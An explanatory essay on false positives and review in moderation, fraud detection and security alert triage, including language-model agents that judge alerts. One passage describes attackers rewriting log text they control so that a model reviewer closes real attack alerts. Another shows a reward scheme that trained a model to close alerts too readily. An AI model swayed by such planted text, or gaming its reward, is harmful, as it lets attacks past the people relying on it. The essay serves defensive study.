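The strongest practical argument against milder actions is that companies use them too freely. Suppose a bank refuses 500 honest customers a day, at a cost of 50 each, or 25,000 in total. It then introduces identity checks, which cost each honest customer 4. The bank now refuses only 50 honest customers a day but checks 5,000 others. The total cost is 50 × 50 + 5,000 × 4 = 22,500, only a tenth lower, and about ten times as many honest customers are affected.

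That may still be an improvement, because the worst harm has become rarer. But the bank will probably overestimate the improvement, since few people complain about a check that takes a minute. A better approach is to set one daily limit on total harm and count every action toward it, with an identity check counting as 4 and a refusal as 50. The bank should also track how often the same customers are affected, because the average can be low even if a small group faces a check every time they pay.

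Repeated mild actions are especially risky when they trigger a severe one, such as a ban after three warnings, because a classifier's errors about one person usually share a cause. If the errors were independent, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of a person's requests would have a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly flagging three in a row. But at launch, a biologist using Fable would have set off the classifier with almost every question about work, so a rule that treated repeated fallbacks as a sign of bad intent would have singled out biologists. Further flags on the same kind of request add almost no evidence until someone has reviewed the first.

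## How well do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch many false positives but can miss a large share. When Michigan rechecked its fraud findings against unemployed people, it reversed 85% of those a computer had made alone and 44% of those that staff had also handled. Reviewers do badly when they have too little time or see only the evidence the machine used, and their correct findings help only if someone acts on them.

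### Discord's banned chessboards

In early July 2026, users of the chat platform Discord reported that it had banned them for posting images of chessboards, spreadsheets and the game Minecraft, whose inventory screen is a grid. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, mentions a user whom Discord permanently banned for alleged child sexual abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot.

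GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Discord compares uploads with known harmful material and expects some false positives, so a member of staff is supposed to review every match before the company acts. Until then, the account should lose only the ability to upload, but a bug banned accounts instead. When reviewers cleared an account, the ban stayed in place, and Discord blamed "the same bug" for that too, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026).

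The bug affected about 8,200 accounts between May and the start of July, and about 200 more over one weekend. Discord says it has restored all of them, but other users dispute this in a note they attached to its post.

The reviewers seem to have done their job by clearing the harmless images. The software failed by imposing the wrong measure before the review and not undoing it afterwards. A reviewer who clears an image and moves on to the next has no reason to check what happened to the account.

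An alarm for a sudden rise in bans would probably have missed the problem. Spread over five to nine weeks, 8,200 bans average 130 to 230 a day, while the weekend that drew attention had about 100 a day. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so neither figure would stand out in its totals. The grids may have helped users recognise that weekend's errors as a pattern. The opening of The Verge's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), describes a week of user complaints before Discord's statement.

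A better alarm would count accounts still banned an hour after a reviewer has cleared them. That number should always be zero, so a single case should set off the alarm, however many users the platform has. Under Discord's own rule, the number of bans with no reviewer's decision on record should also be zero. Either count would probably have exposed the bug in May.

### Forty-two reviewers

Review also fails when there is too much of it to do. Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads a day, flags 0.1% of them, and allows two minutes for each review:

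flagged uploads = 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 a day

review time = 10,000 × 2 minutes ≈ 333 hours a day

reviewers = 333 ÷ 8 ≈ 42

The platform needs 42 reviewers working at full speed every day of the year, or about 78 if they work five days a week and spend six hours of each day on reviews.

Now suppose that flags triple to 30,000 a day and the platform hires no more reviewers. The team still reviews 10,000, so the backlog grows by 20,000 cases a day. After a week it holds 140,000 cases, so a pause that was meant to be brief lasts two weeks. The backlog doesn't shrink when flags return to normal, because 10,000 new cases a day occupy the whole team. Ten extra reviewers could clear 2,400 old cases a day and would need about two months to clear the backlog.

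A single unseen category can cause such a rise. At the rates Canale measured for MalConv, the number of flags would triple if only 0.6% of files came from an unseen family of compilers. The queue would then overflow just when the classifier was making unusually many mistakes.

The team can keep up by spending 40 seconds on each case instead of two minutes. The backlog then disappears from the charts, but more errors may go uncorrected. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security teams, defines measures for the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision and the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious. In the example, the first is 67% if reviewers keep to two minutes and zero if they rush. The second can show whether rushing leads to more of these mistakes, but measuring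 it requires knowing which alerts were harmless.

### YouTube without most of its reviewers

In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. According to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let software remove more videos without review, knowing that some would be harmless. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining staff could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online.

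The figures below combine YouTube's reinstatement rates with removals from Tubefilter (2020), exact appeal counts from MyJoyOnline, and second-quarter reinstatements from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
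| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated per 1,000 removed | 7 | 14 |

Uploaders appealed against just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. If appeals and reinstatements would otherwise have stayed at first-quarter levels, there were about 160,000 additional appeals and 120,000 additional reinstatements, so about three quarters of the additional appeals succeeded.

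The total number of wrongful removals is unknown, but it was at least 161,000. The 50% rate can't be applied to all 11.4 million because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reviewers, because YouTube changed its standards at the same time. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Some of the additional errors came from this change, and it's unclear how many of them reviewers would have caught.

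YouTube says that each quarter its reviewers find millions of videos flagged by software that don't break the rules, which is a better indication of what reviewers normally contribute. With 6.1 million removals in the first quarter, even two million such findings would mean that people were rejecting about a quarter of the flags. By September 2020 the company was bringing reviewers back, and its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the machines could not be "as precise as humans".

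YouTube limited the harm to uploaders. It normally gives a strike to an account that breaks the rules, but during this period it gave none for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. This made uploaders much less likely to lose their channels when the software removed harmless videos.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. The agency later rechecked tens of thousands of its own decisions and published separate results for those MiDAS had made alone and those that also involved staff.

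MiDAS was largely rule-based. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had supplied. When an employer's wage records didn't match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. If the person didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if the person ticked certain answers, even if they said in another answer that the mistake was unintentional. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and the agency could collect it from tax refunds and wages.

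The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped these fully automatic findings in August 2015. In 2017, it published the results for 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
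| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

People often quote a higher error rate of 93% from an earlier check of only some of the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that figure.

A reversal also didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. The computer, which had no means of judging intent, had often identified an overpayment correctly but wrongly classified it as fraud.

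Investigators may have cut the error rate by half, but the agency didn't assign cases to them at random, and the cases it referred could have been stronger from the start. The "human involvement" was also slight in some files. An examiner opened a file on one plaintiff in the court case in May 2014. Nobody answered the questionnaire, and a year later MiDAS produced a fraud finding and a bill for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. In another plaintiff's file, a named employee had opened the cases, and a witness for the agency attributed the decisions to an examiner, but the system's log listed an automatic batch as their source. The decisions had passed through their final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

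Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement. The agency reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, it had spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose someone is out of work for nine weeks and then earns $5,200 in the last four. Averaging assigns them $400 in each of the 13 weeks, which makes their honest claims for the first nine weeks look fraudulent. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

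The court found that staff could make fraud findings themselves, but with the same logic trees as the computer. Adding a person therefore gave little protection against errors in the rules. An investigator who applied the same averaging to the same records would reach the same wrong answer.

Some of these reversals may also have been mistaken. The agency reversed a finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get. The 44% therefore probably overstates how many people were innocent, though no published figure shows by how much.

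### Alarms that nobody believes

Security teams face the opposite temptation, to dismiss alarms without examining them, which they call alert fatigue. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes it as a combination of many alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure that makes analysts less attentive and their decisions less consistent.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts the standard example, the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A $1.6 million detection system that Target had recently bought detected the attackers' malware and raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off, as many security teams do because they don't trust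 the alarms enough to risk disrupting the business. In this case, a classifier acting alone would have done better than the people checking it.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security team members and interviewed 21 from seven teams. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Yet 18 thought that people had to be involved in detecting possible attacks and in the initial analysis. The samples were small and the researchers recruited through their contacts, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. An earlier study found that analysts didn't regard false positives as a serious problem.

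The interviews suggest one reason for the disagreement. Analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened, from "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected what it was told to look for but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. For example, an alert about an outdated version of Java is correct but pointless if an old system needs that version. The analysts attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove these, because recognising them requires information about the organisation that isn't in the event itself.

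Teams can stop a detection rule from alerting on harmless activity by adding an exception. This saves time every day, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist. An attacker whose activity matches an exception raises no alarm. McAfee's customers took the same risk on a larger scale when they excluded svchost.exe from scanning.

Incentives can make fatigue worse. Some employers judge analysts by the number of alerts they close. Under that measure, an analyst who spends an hour on one doubtful alert looks less productive than one who dismisses thirty.

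### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well 12 full-time analysts at a European security team judge alarms when they know that someone is checking. The analysts reviewed six cases from the team's own systems, including a burst of 15 alerts from the company's routine scan for weaknesses and an infected file that the antivirus program had already quarantined. For each case, they had to decide whether the alarm was true and explain why in their own words.

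The analysts gave the right verdict in about 60 of 72 answers (83%) but identified the actual cause in only 28 (39%), so at least 32 correct verdicts came without a correct explanation. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. Some analysts complained of missing information, although they had the tools to find it.

An analyst needs only a correct verdict to release a wrongly blocked file, but must know what caused the false alarm to correct the rule behind it and prevent similar ones. A vague explanation can lead the analyst to write an exception that is much too broad.

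An accuracy of 83% sounds respectable, but it isn't nearly enough when threats are rare. Suppose that 100 of the platform's 10,000 daily flags are real threats and that reviewers are wrong about 17% of both kinds. They confirm 83 threats and 1,683 harmless uploads. The precision of the confirmed verdicts is:

83 ÷ (83 + 1,683) ≈ 5%

Review spares more than 8,000 innocent users, a large benefit, but 95% of the bans that a person confirms are still wrong. Seventeen threats also escape a ban. The 83% figure comes from one team and a handful of cases chosen to vary in difficulty, so reviewers of chessboards should do far better. But base rates affect the precision of people as much as that of machines, and human confirmation alone is little evidence of precision.

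### The pull of the machine's verdict

That calculation assumes that reviewers form their own opinion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict instead, and it can coexist with alert fatigue in the same organisation. A tired analyst tends to do whatever takes least effort, which means ignoring alarms that have no effect until someone acts, as at Target, and leaving in place any action the machine has already taken.

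The US veterans' administration introduced software to rate veterans' disabilities. Citing a paper by the judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the software awarded significantly more than human raters would have. But only 2% of 1.4 million automatic ratings were later overridden.

A low override rate doesn't prove bias by itself. If a machine is right 98% of the time, reviewers should overturn about 2% of its verdicts. The rate here is suspicious because there is evidence of systematic overpayment, but bias isn't the only possible explanation, since veterans who receive too much are unlikely to complain. Comparing the override rate with the error rate is more useful for threat classifiers. If random checks show that 70% of a filter's blocks are wrong, as in the earlier payment example, and reviewers overturn only 10% of the blocks,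 they are approving most of the errors.

Suppose reviewers examine 30% of cases, judge those with 83% accuracy, and accept the machine's verdict on the rest. They would then correct about 25% of the false positives (0.30 × 0.83). Training them to judge perfectly would raise this to only 30%, whereas having them examine every case at their current accuracy would raise it to 83%.

### What makes a review effective

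Reviewers need enough time, and the simplest way to provide it is to limit flags to what the reviewers can handle. A platform with 42 reviewers can raise its threshold until it flags no more than 10,000 uploads a day. YouTube rejected this option in 2020. It lets more threats through, so it is a poor choice where each one does great damage, but the company does not commit to more review than it can provide. One reason to use language models as reviewers is that hiring people takes too long to absorb a sudden rise in flags.

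Reviewers also need evidence that the classifier didn't have. How much they need depends on the item. A glance is enough to see that a chessboard isn't abuse material, but a reviewer can't tell from wage records whether a person meant to deceive. In Michigan's interim review, 15% of the reversals followed contact with the claimant that produced new information, and another 7.5% used information that had reached the agency after its original decision. A reviewer of payments can call the customer, and a reviewer of files can run them on an isolated machine. Hiding the classifier's score until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion should also help, because the reviewer can't simply copy the score.

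Reviewers need to be able to reverse a decision as easily as they can confirm it. CSG, a consulting company that advised Michigan's agency, had recommended that an examiner review each of the system's proposed findings, but its plan would have required a manager's approval only when the examiner disagreed with the system. An examiner with 40 cases waiting has a good reason to agree under such a rule. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. Requiring a second opinion on a random sample of all decisions would check for careless reversals without discouraging justified ones.

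Planted test cases measure whether all this works. The operator adds items to the queue whose correct answers it already knows, makes them look like ordinary cases, and records how reviewers decide. If they clear 60 of 100 planted harmless items, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%:

0.60 ± 2 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.10

At two minutes each, 100 tests a week take the team less than three and a half hours. The tests must include real threats, because otherwise a reviewer who clears everything would get a perfect score. They should also include new kinds of harmless item, such as files from the latest compiler, because reviewers most need to catch the classifier's errors on those.

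The same method can test the software around the reviewers. Every day, Discord could have used a test account to upload a harmless image known to trigger a match, waited for a reviewer to clear it, and checked whether the account still worked. On the first day of the bug, this test would have shown that the account was banned and stayed banned after the review.

Finally, the operator has to decide in advance what happens to cases that reviewers don't get to. Suppose 20,000 flagged accounts are waiting, and 1% belong to real offenders. Keeping them all banned punishes 19,800 innocent people, while releasing them all restores the accounts of 200 offenders. Often the platform can instead keep the suspicious image hidden and restore the rest of the account after a day. Innocent users then lose one image each, though offenders can upload others.

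Attackers can also exploit the default by flooding the review queue with harmless lookalikes. If unreviewed items go through after a day, a real threat can go through with them, but if they stay blocked, the flood can keep thousands of innocent people locked out. Putting the most dangerous categories in a separate queue, with its own reviewers and a default of blocking, limits the risk of releasing a real threat without imposing the risk of lockouts on everyone else.

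## Can a second AI system do the reviewing?

A second AI system can do much of the reviewing, but it shouldn't make the final decision on every case. In tests, language models removed most false alarms within seconds, but they also dismissed many real attacks, especially when their searches found nothing. A reviewer that shares the first system's evidence or training can also repeat its mistakes. Results improved when a separate judge made the decision or a fixed rule limited which cases the model could close.

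### How an agent handles an alert

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search of a company's logs. Given a security alert, it reads which rule fired, on which machine, for which account and when. It then searches for related activity, such as other logins from the same address in the same hour, and either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to an analyst. A needless escalation wastes some of the analyst's time, but if the agent closes an alert about a real attack, an analyst may never see it.

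Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a test of this task called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a working security system and sampled 1,247 alerts. An attack had caused 225 of them, mostly by scanning a web server for hidden folders and weaknesses. The other 1,022 were harmless, and many came from ordinary logins to a mail server. The agent received one alert at a time and had to find all other evidence itself.

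Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising the reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Runs up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40%) |
| ReAct | Runs up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) |
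| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then asks and answers checking questions | 158 (70%) |

The simplest method missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most.

### Why empty searches closed the case

ReAct dismissed 30% of attack alerts when its searches found at least one record, and 99% when they found none. But a search can find nothing even when the attack is real. The agent may have searched the wrong hour or the wrong name, or the attack may have left only a single trace.

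An alert that an agent dismissed after empty searches was about as likely to be part of an attack as one picked at random. Across the five methods, 1,148 investigations ended in dismissal without finding any records. In 211 of these (18.4%), the alert came from the attack, compared with 18.0% of alerts in the whole sample. The other 937 dismissals were correct, as expected when most alerts are harmless.

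Some attacks leave few traces, which could explain both the empty searches and the wrong verdicts. A comparison of two methods suggests that the agents also misread empty results. When their searches returned records, Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated similar shares of attack alerts, 72% and 70%. But ReAct ended up with no records much more often, and it missed more attacks overall.

The agents also gathered less evidence before closing an alert, the riskier decision, than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating. None of the five methods required a more thorough search before closing.

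### When a model reviews its own verdict

Self-Refine changed 95 of its verdicts on review. It corrected 16 errors and spoiled 79 correct verdicts. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and spoiled 132.

A review stage reduces errors only if more than half of its reversals are right, which is hard to achieve when most of the first verdicts are already correct. About 91% of Self-Refine's first verdicts were correct, so reversing verdicts at random would have introduced about ten errors for every one it fixed. Only 17% of Self-Refine's reversals were right, so it introduced about five errors for every one it fixed. That is better than chance, but it still increased the total number of errors.

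Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, which raised its false positives from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly changed escalations to dismissals, and it dismissed 54 of the 121 attack alerts it had initially caught. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had found no new records since its first verdict and reinterpreted the same evidence with its earlier reasoning still in view.

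### AIDA's challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which gives the investigation, the challenge and the decision to separate agents:

1. A Strategist chooses the searches. An ordinary program runs them and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
2. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the records that support it.
3. An Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
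4. A Judge weighs both sides and closes the alert, escalates it or orders another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack before it escalates an alert. It can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if a search that found nothing was thorough enough to justify closing.

In one case, the Strategist proposed with 95% confidence that seven successful mail logins within three minutes were an attack. The Adversary pointed out that all seven came from one internal address, with no failed attempts, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

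On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 230 alerts, or 18.4%, and only 12 of those were harmless. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The fall in missed attacks came from the Strategist, not the Judge. The Strategist's verdicts missed only seven attack alerts before the Judge reviewed them. The Judge correctly overturned 31 verdicts, but each time the alert was harmless and the Strategist had wanted to escalate it. The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of this low count, because they treat a missed attack as far worse than a needless escalation and include the warning that finding no related events doesn't show that an alert is harmless.

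A smaller test on 300 alerts supports this reading, because the Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system. Letting the Adversary make the final decision instead of the Judge raised false positives from one to nine. Removing the Adversary made no statistically significant difference and cut the text processed by more than half. So there is good evidence for using a separate judge, but not yet for adding a separate challenger.

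The test was also easier than it looks from the headline result, because two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA did. The agents didn't know this, so they still had to investigate. But the test provides little evidence of how well they can separate attacks from harmless activity that triggers the same rule. Only five alerts came from the other two phases of the attack, and AIDA missed four of them.

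AIDA did well on a second set of logs, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts and raising two false alarms. Its performance depends on the underlying model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, while the older Llama 3.1 8B missed 91% of the attacks.

### If one alert in a thousand is an attack

AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-positive rate of about 1.2%. In ALERT-BENCH, where 18% of alerts came from an attack, that gave a precision of 95%. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, and both error rates stayed the same, the result would be very different:

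precision = (0.001 × 0.969) ÷ (0.001 × 0.969 + 0.999 × 0.0117) ≈ 8%

A company with 10,000 such alerts a day would have ten real ones. AIDA would escalate about 127 alerts, about 117 of them harmless. This would be a great improvement for the analysts, who could read all 127 in just over four hours at two minutes each. But AIDA would also close a real attack alert about once every three days.

If the same verdict automatically isolated a computer, more than nine in ten isolations would be wrong. The Judge still makes a large difference at this base rate. Without its 31 corrections, the false-positive rate would have been 4.2% and precision about 2%.

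### False alarms removed, attacks erased

Canale tested language models as the last stage of detection in the simulated company. Earlier stages had combined weak signals into alerts. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it, along with facts such as an employee's role and usual working hours. If it answered "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed the alert.

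Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite each removed about 90% of the false positives, cutting them from about 33 a day to about three. But they also closed alerts for real attacks. An attack can set off several alerts, so it disappears from the analysts' queue only when the model closes all of them. Of the 39 attacks the earlier stages had detected, flash-lite removed 17 (44%) from the queue this way, and Gemini 4 removed 12 (31%).

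Over the day and a half that Canale scored, Gemini 4 filtered out about 44 false alarms for analysts but also dismissed 12 real attacks, or fewer than four false alarms for each dismissed attack. Hardly any company would accept that ratio. With a hundredth as many attacks and the same error rates, it would filter out about 370 false alarms per dismissed attack, which a badly overloaded team might accept.

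One remedy is a fixed policy on which alerts the model may close. Canale first let it close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the earlier stages had scored the risk below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had dismissed, but added 4.6 false positives a day.

A complete system did better by applying the policy before any alert reached the model. It sent rare, severe signals and all alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more straight to analysts. Across three simulated companies, the earlier stages detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 erased none of the other 25 and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three newly generated companies, it erased 4 of 23.

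It was partly luck that no attack was missed entirely. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed parts of attacks, but each of those attacks still had another alert open. The policy gives firmer assurance, because even a model that closed every alert it received could have missed at most 25 of the 127 attacks.

The policy also helps against attackers who try to influence the reviewer. An attacker can choose some of the text in logs, such as the stated reason for using emergency access. Canale had an automated attacker rewrite such text and try again after each failure. Among attacks that flash-lite hadn't already closed, 56% succeeded within eight attempts without the policy and 30% with it. Against Gemini 4, 17% succeeded within four attempts without the policy and 8% with it. Plausible explanations worked, but direct instructions to the model rarely did. A reviewer should therefore check explanations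 in the logs against a record the attacker can't edit.

Training can make a model too willing to close alerts. Canale trained a small model on labelled alerts and tested it on types of attack missing from its training data. It wrongly closed 36% of those attack alerts. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs.

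The reward may explain this. Closing a harmless alert earned 1 point and sending it for review earned nothing. Closing an attack cost 1 point and sending it for review earned half a point. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected rewards are:

close: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

review: 0.5p

Closing has a higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4, whereas the shop in the earlier example would allow a payment without review only when the probability of fraud was below 0.025. Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis because a fivefold increase in the penalty for closing an attack had mixed results. A second round of training on labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, lowered the share of unfamiliar attacks that were wrongly closed to 13%.

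### Letting the model act

Canale also simulated what happens when the model's verdict triggers a response. The simulation used the same 73 attacks, including those that the earlier stages had missed. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks in a median time of 28.7 minutes, and staff did 76 reviews a day.

Under automatic containment, the system immediately isolated the affected account or machine if the verdict was "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed the alert if the verdict was "benign", and a person handled all other alerts. This setup contained only 17 attacks, but it did so in a median of 8.9 minutes and with six reviews a day. The system took 16 automatic actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as an engineer's work during an emergency.

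The gain in speed matters because intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move to a second machine, according to CrowdStrike, about the same as the median for human review. However, the two medians come from different sets of attacks, and the 17 that the system contained may have been more obvious.

A stricter policy acted only at a confidence of 0.95 or more. It took 14 actions a day, about two fewer than before, and roughly a third of the avoided actions would have been wrongful. Wrongful actions fell to 1.3 a day, and their share of all actions fell from about 13% to 9%. A higher threshold helps a little, but most of the wrongful actions were taken at very high confidence.

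Automatic containment probably stopped fewer attacks because the model could also close alerts. Companies can let the model isolate machines but have a person review every alert it would have closed. This should keep most of the speed and miss fewer attacks, but it would bring back most of the 76 daily reviews. Canale recommends automatic action only for a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

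The simulated company had 200 employees and about 49 attacks a day, so most automatic actions were bound to be responses to real attacks. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the system would take about 0.14 correct actions a day and still two wrongful ones, so 93% of its actions would be wrong. The response test also covered only one two-day run, with complete logs from every system. It shows how speed can trade off against missed attacks, but its error rates shouldn't be applied to a real company.

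### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta has made this change on a far larger scale. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and that the company would rely less on outside contractors. By June, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises the report and adds that the share should reach 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of about half the requests to 2025.

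The Financial Times reported expected savings of billions of dollars, but Meta denies that cost is the motive and points to quality. Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more actual violations. The models also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and Meta can add capacity in any of them as needed.

The 13% reduction is much smaller than the cut of more than 60% that Meta reported in March for one category, sexual solicitation. A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors in total. If reviewers made 100 mistakes in a batch of posts, the models would make 87. If cheaper review led Meta to check twice as many posts, the models would make 174. Meta's figure combines harmless posts that the models removed with harmful ones they left up, so it doesn't show how many more or fewer users wrongly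 lost a post.

Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the models still block or hide harmless posts, that Meta is moving too fast and that it doesn't measure performance well enough, which Meta disputes. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian article that describes "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports from the same article that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that wrongly moderated users find it harder to get help.

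Both accounts could be true. Suppose reviewers had the same error rate in every language, and the models made 25% fewer mistakes on 80% of the posts but 35% more on the other 20%:

0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 1.35 = 0.87

The average would match the improvement Meta claims, while one user in five would receive worse decisions. The employees are anonymous and see only part of the system, so their accounts aren't enough to establish how common such errors are. Publishing error rates by language and type of content would settle much of the dispute. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomes the wider reach and the relief for reviewers who would otherwise see the worst material. It also calls for more data, more openness about the results and independent oversight.

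Before using a model, Meta compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a higher standard than comparing it with an average reviewer, but it can't reveal mistakes that the experienced reviewers also make. According to heise online, Meta also trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If reviewers had regularly mistaken a harmless phrase in some dialect for a threat, the models could learn the same mistake, and the mistake could pass the test.

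Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Error rates measured with one model don't carry over to another, so each switch requires new tests.

### When the reviewer repeats the mistake

A reviewer that is right 95% of the time overall may do much worse on the classifier's false positives. The relevant figure is its error rate on the items the classifier got wrong.

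Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless posts. If an AI reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of those decisions, 50 posts stay blocked. But suppose 300 of the posts contain a new slang word that was absent from both systems' training data, and the reviewer wrongly confirms 90% of those. It then confirms 270 of those 300 and 35 of the other 700, so 305 posts stay blocked. Tests on familiar posts would still show a 5% error rate.

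Systems trained on similar data can fail together because they learn the same shortcuts and labelling errors. Two models trained on harmless software from the same few compilers could both reject files from a new compiler, as MalConv did. Buying the reviewer from a different company doesn't necessarily help, since both companies may have trained on the same public data.

Tsegai and colleagues' results show how strongly errors can overlap. If the five reasoning methods had missed attacks independently, all five would have missed the same alert about 9 times, but they did so 26 times. The overlap between different models was even greater. On the 300 alerts, AIDA made five errors with GPT-4.1 and five with Qwen3.5. The two versions disagreed on only two alerts, so they must have shared four of their five errors. With independent errors, they would be expected to share fewer than 0.1.

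Training may not be the cause, since both versions followed the same instructions and used the same search tools. Some alerts also lacked the information needed to judge them. In the full test, three of AIDA's seven misses involved log entries that differed from harmless ones only in details such as the time. In the second set of logs, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once and found nothing but the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted the verdict, and AIDA missed the attack. The separate roles had corrected many reasoning errors, but they couldn't correct this mistake because they all relied on the same incomplete evidence.

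To be independent, the second system therefore first needs evidence that the first did not use. It can run a suspicious file or look up an approved maintenance plan, if the first system did neither. Tsegai and colleagues cite studies in which agents conformed to earlier answers, so the second system, like a human reviewer, should form its own view before it sees the first verdict. Different training labels and different kinds of model also help, as with the probe and the classifier in Anthropic's cascade.

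An operator can measure whether these steps have worked by running the reviewer on two sets of harmless items. One set contains the classifier's known false positives, from random releases or planted test cases, and the other contains items the classifier judged correctly. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of both sets, its errors are probably independent of the classifier's. If it flags 5% of the correctly judged items and 30% of the false positives, the two systems share a weakness. As with the planted tests for human reviewers, the set of false positives should include new kinds of harmless items.

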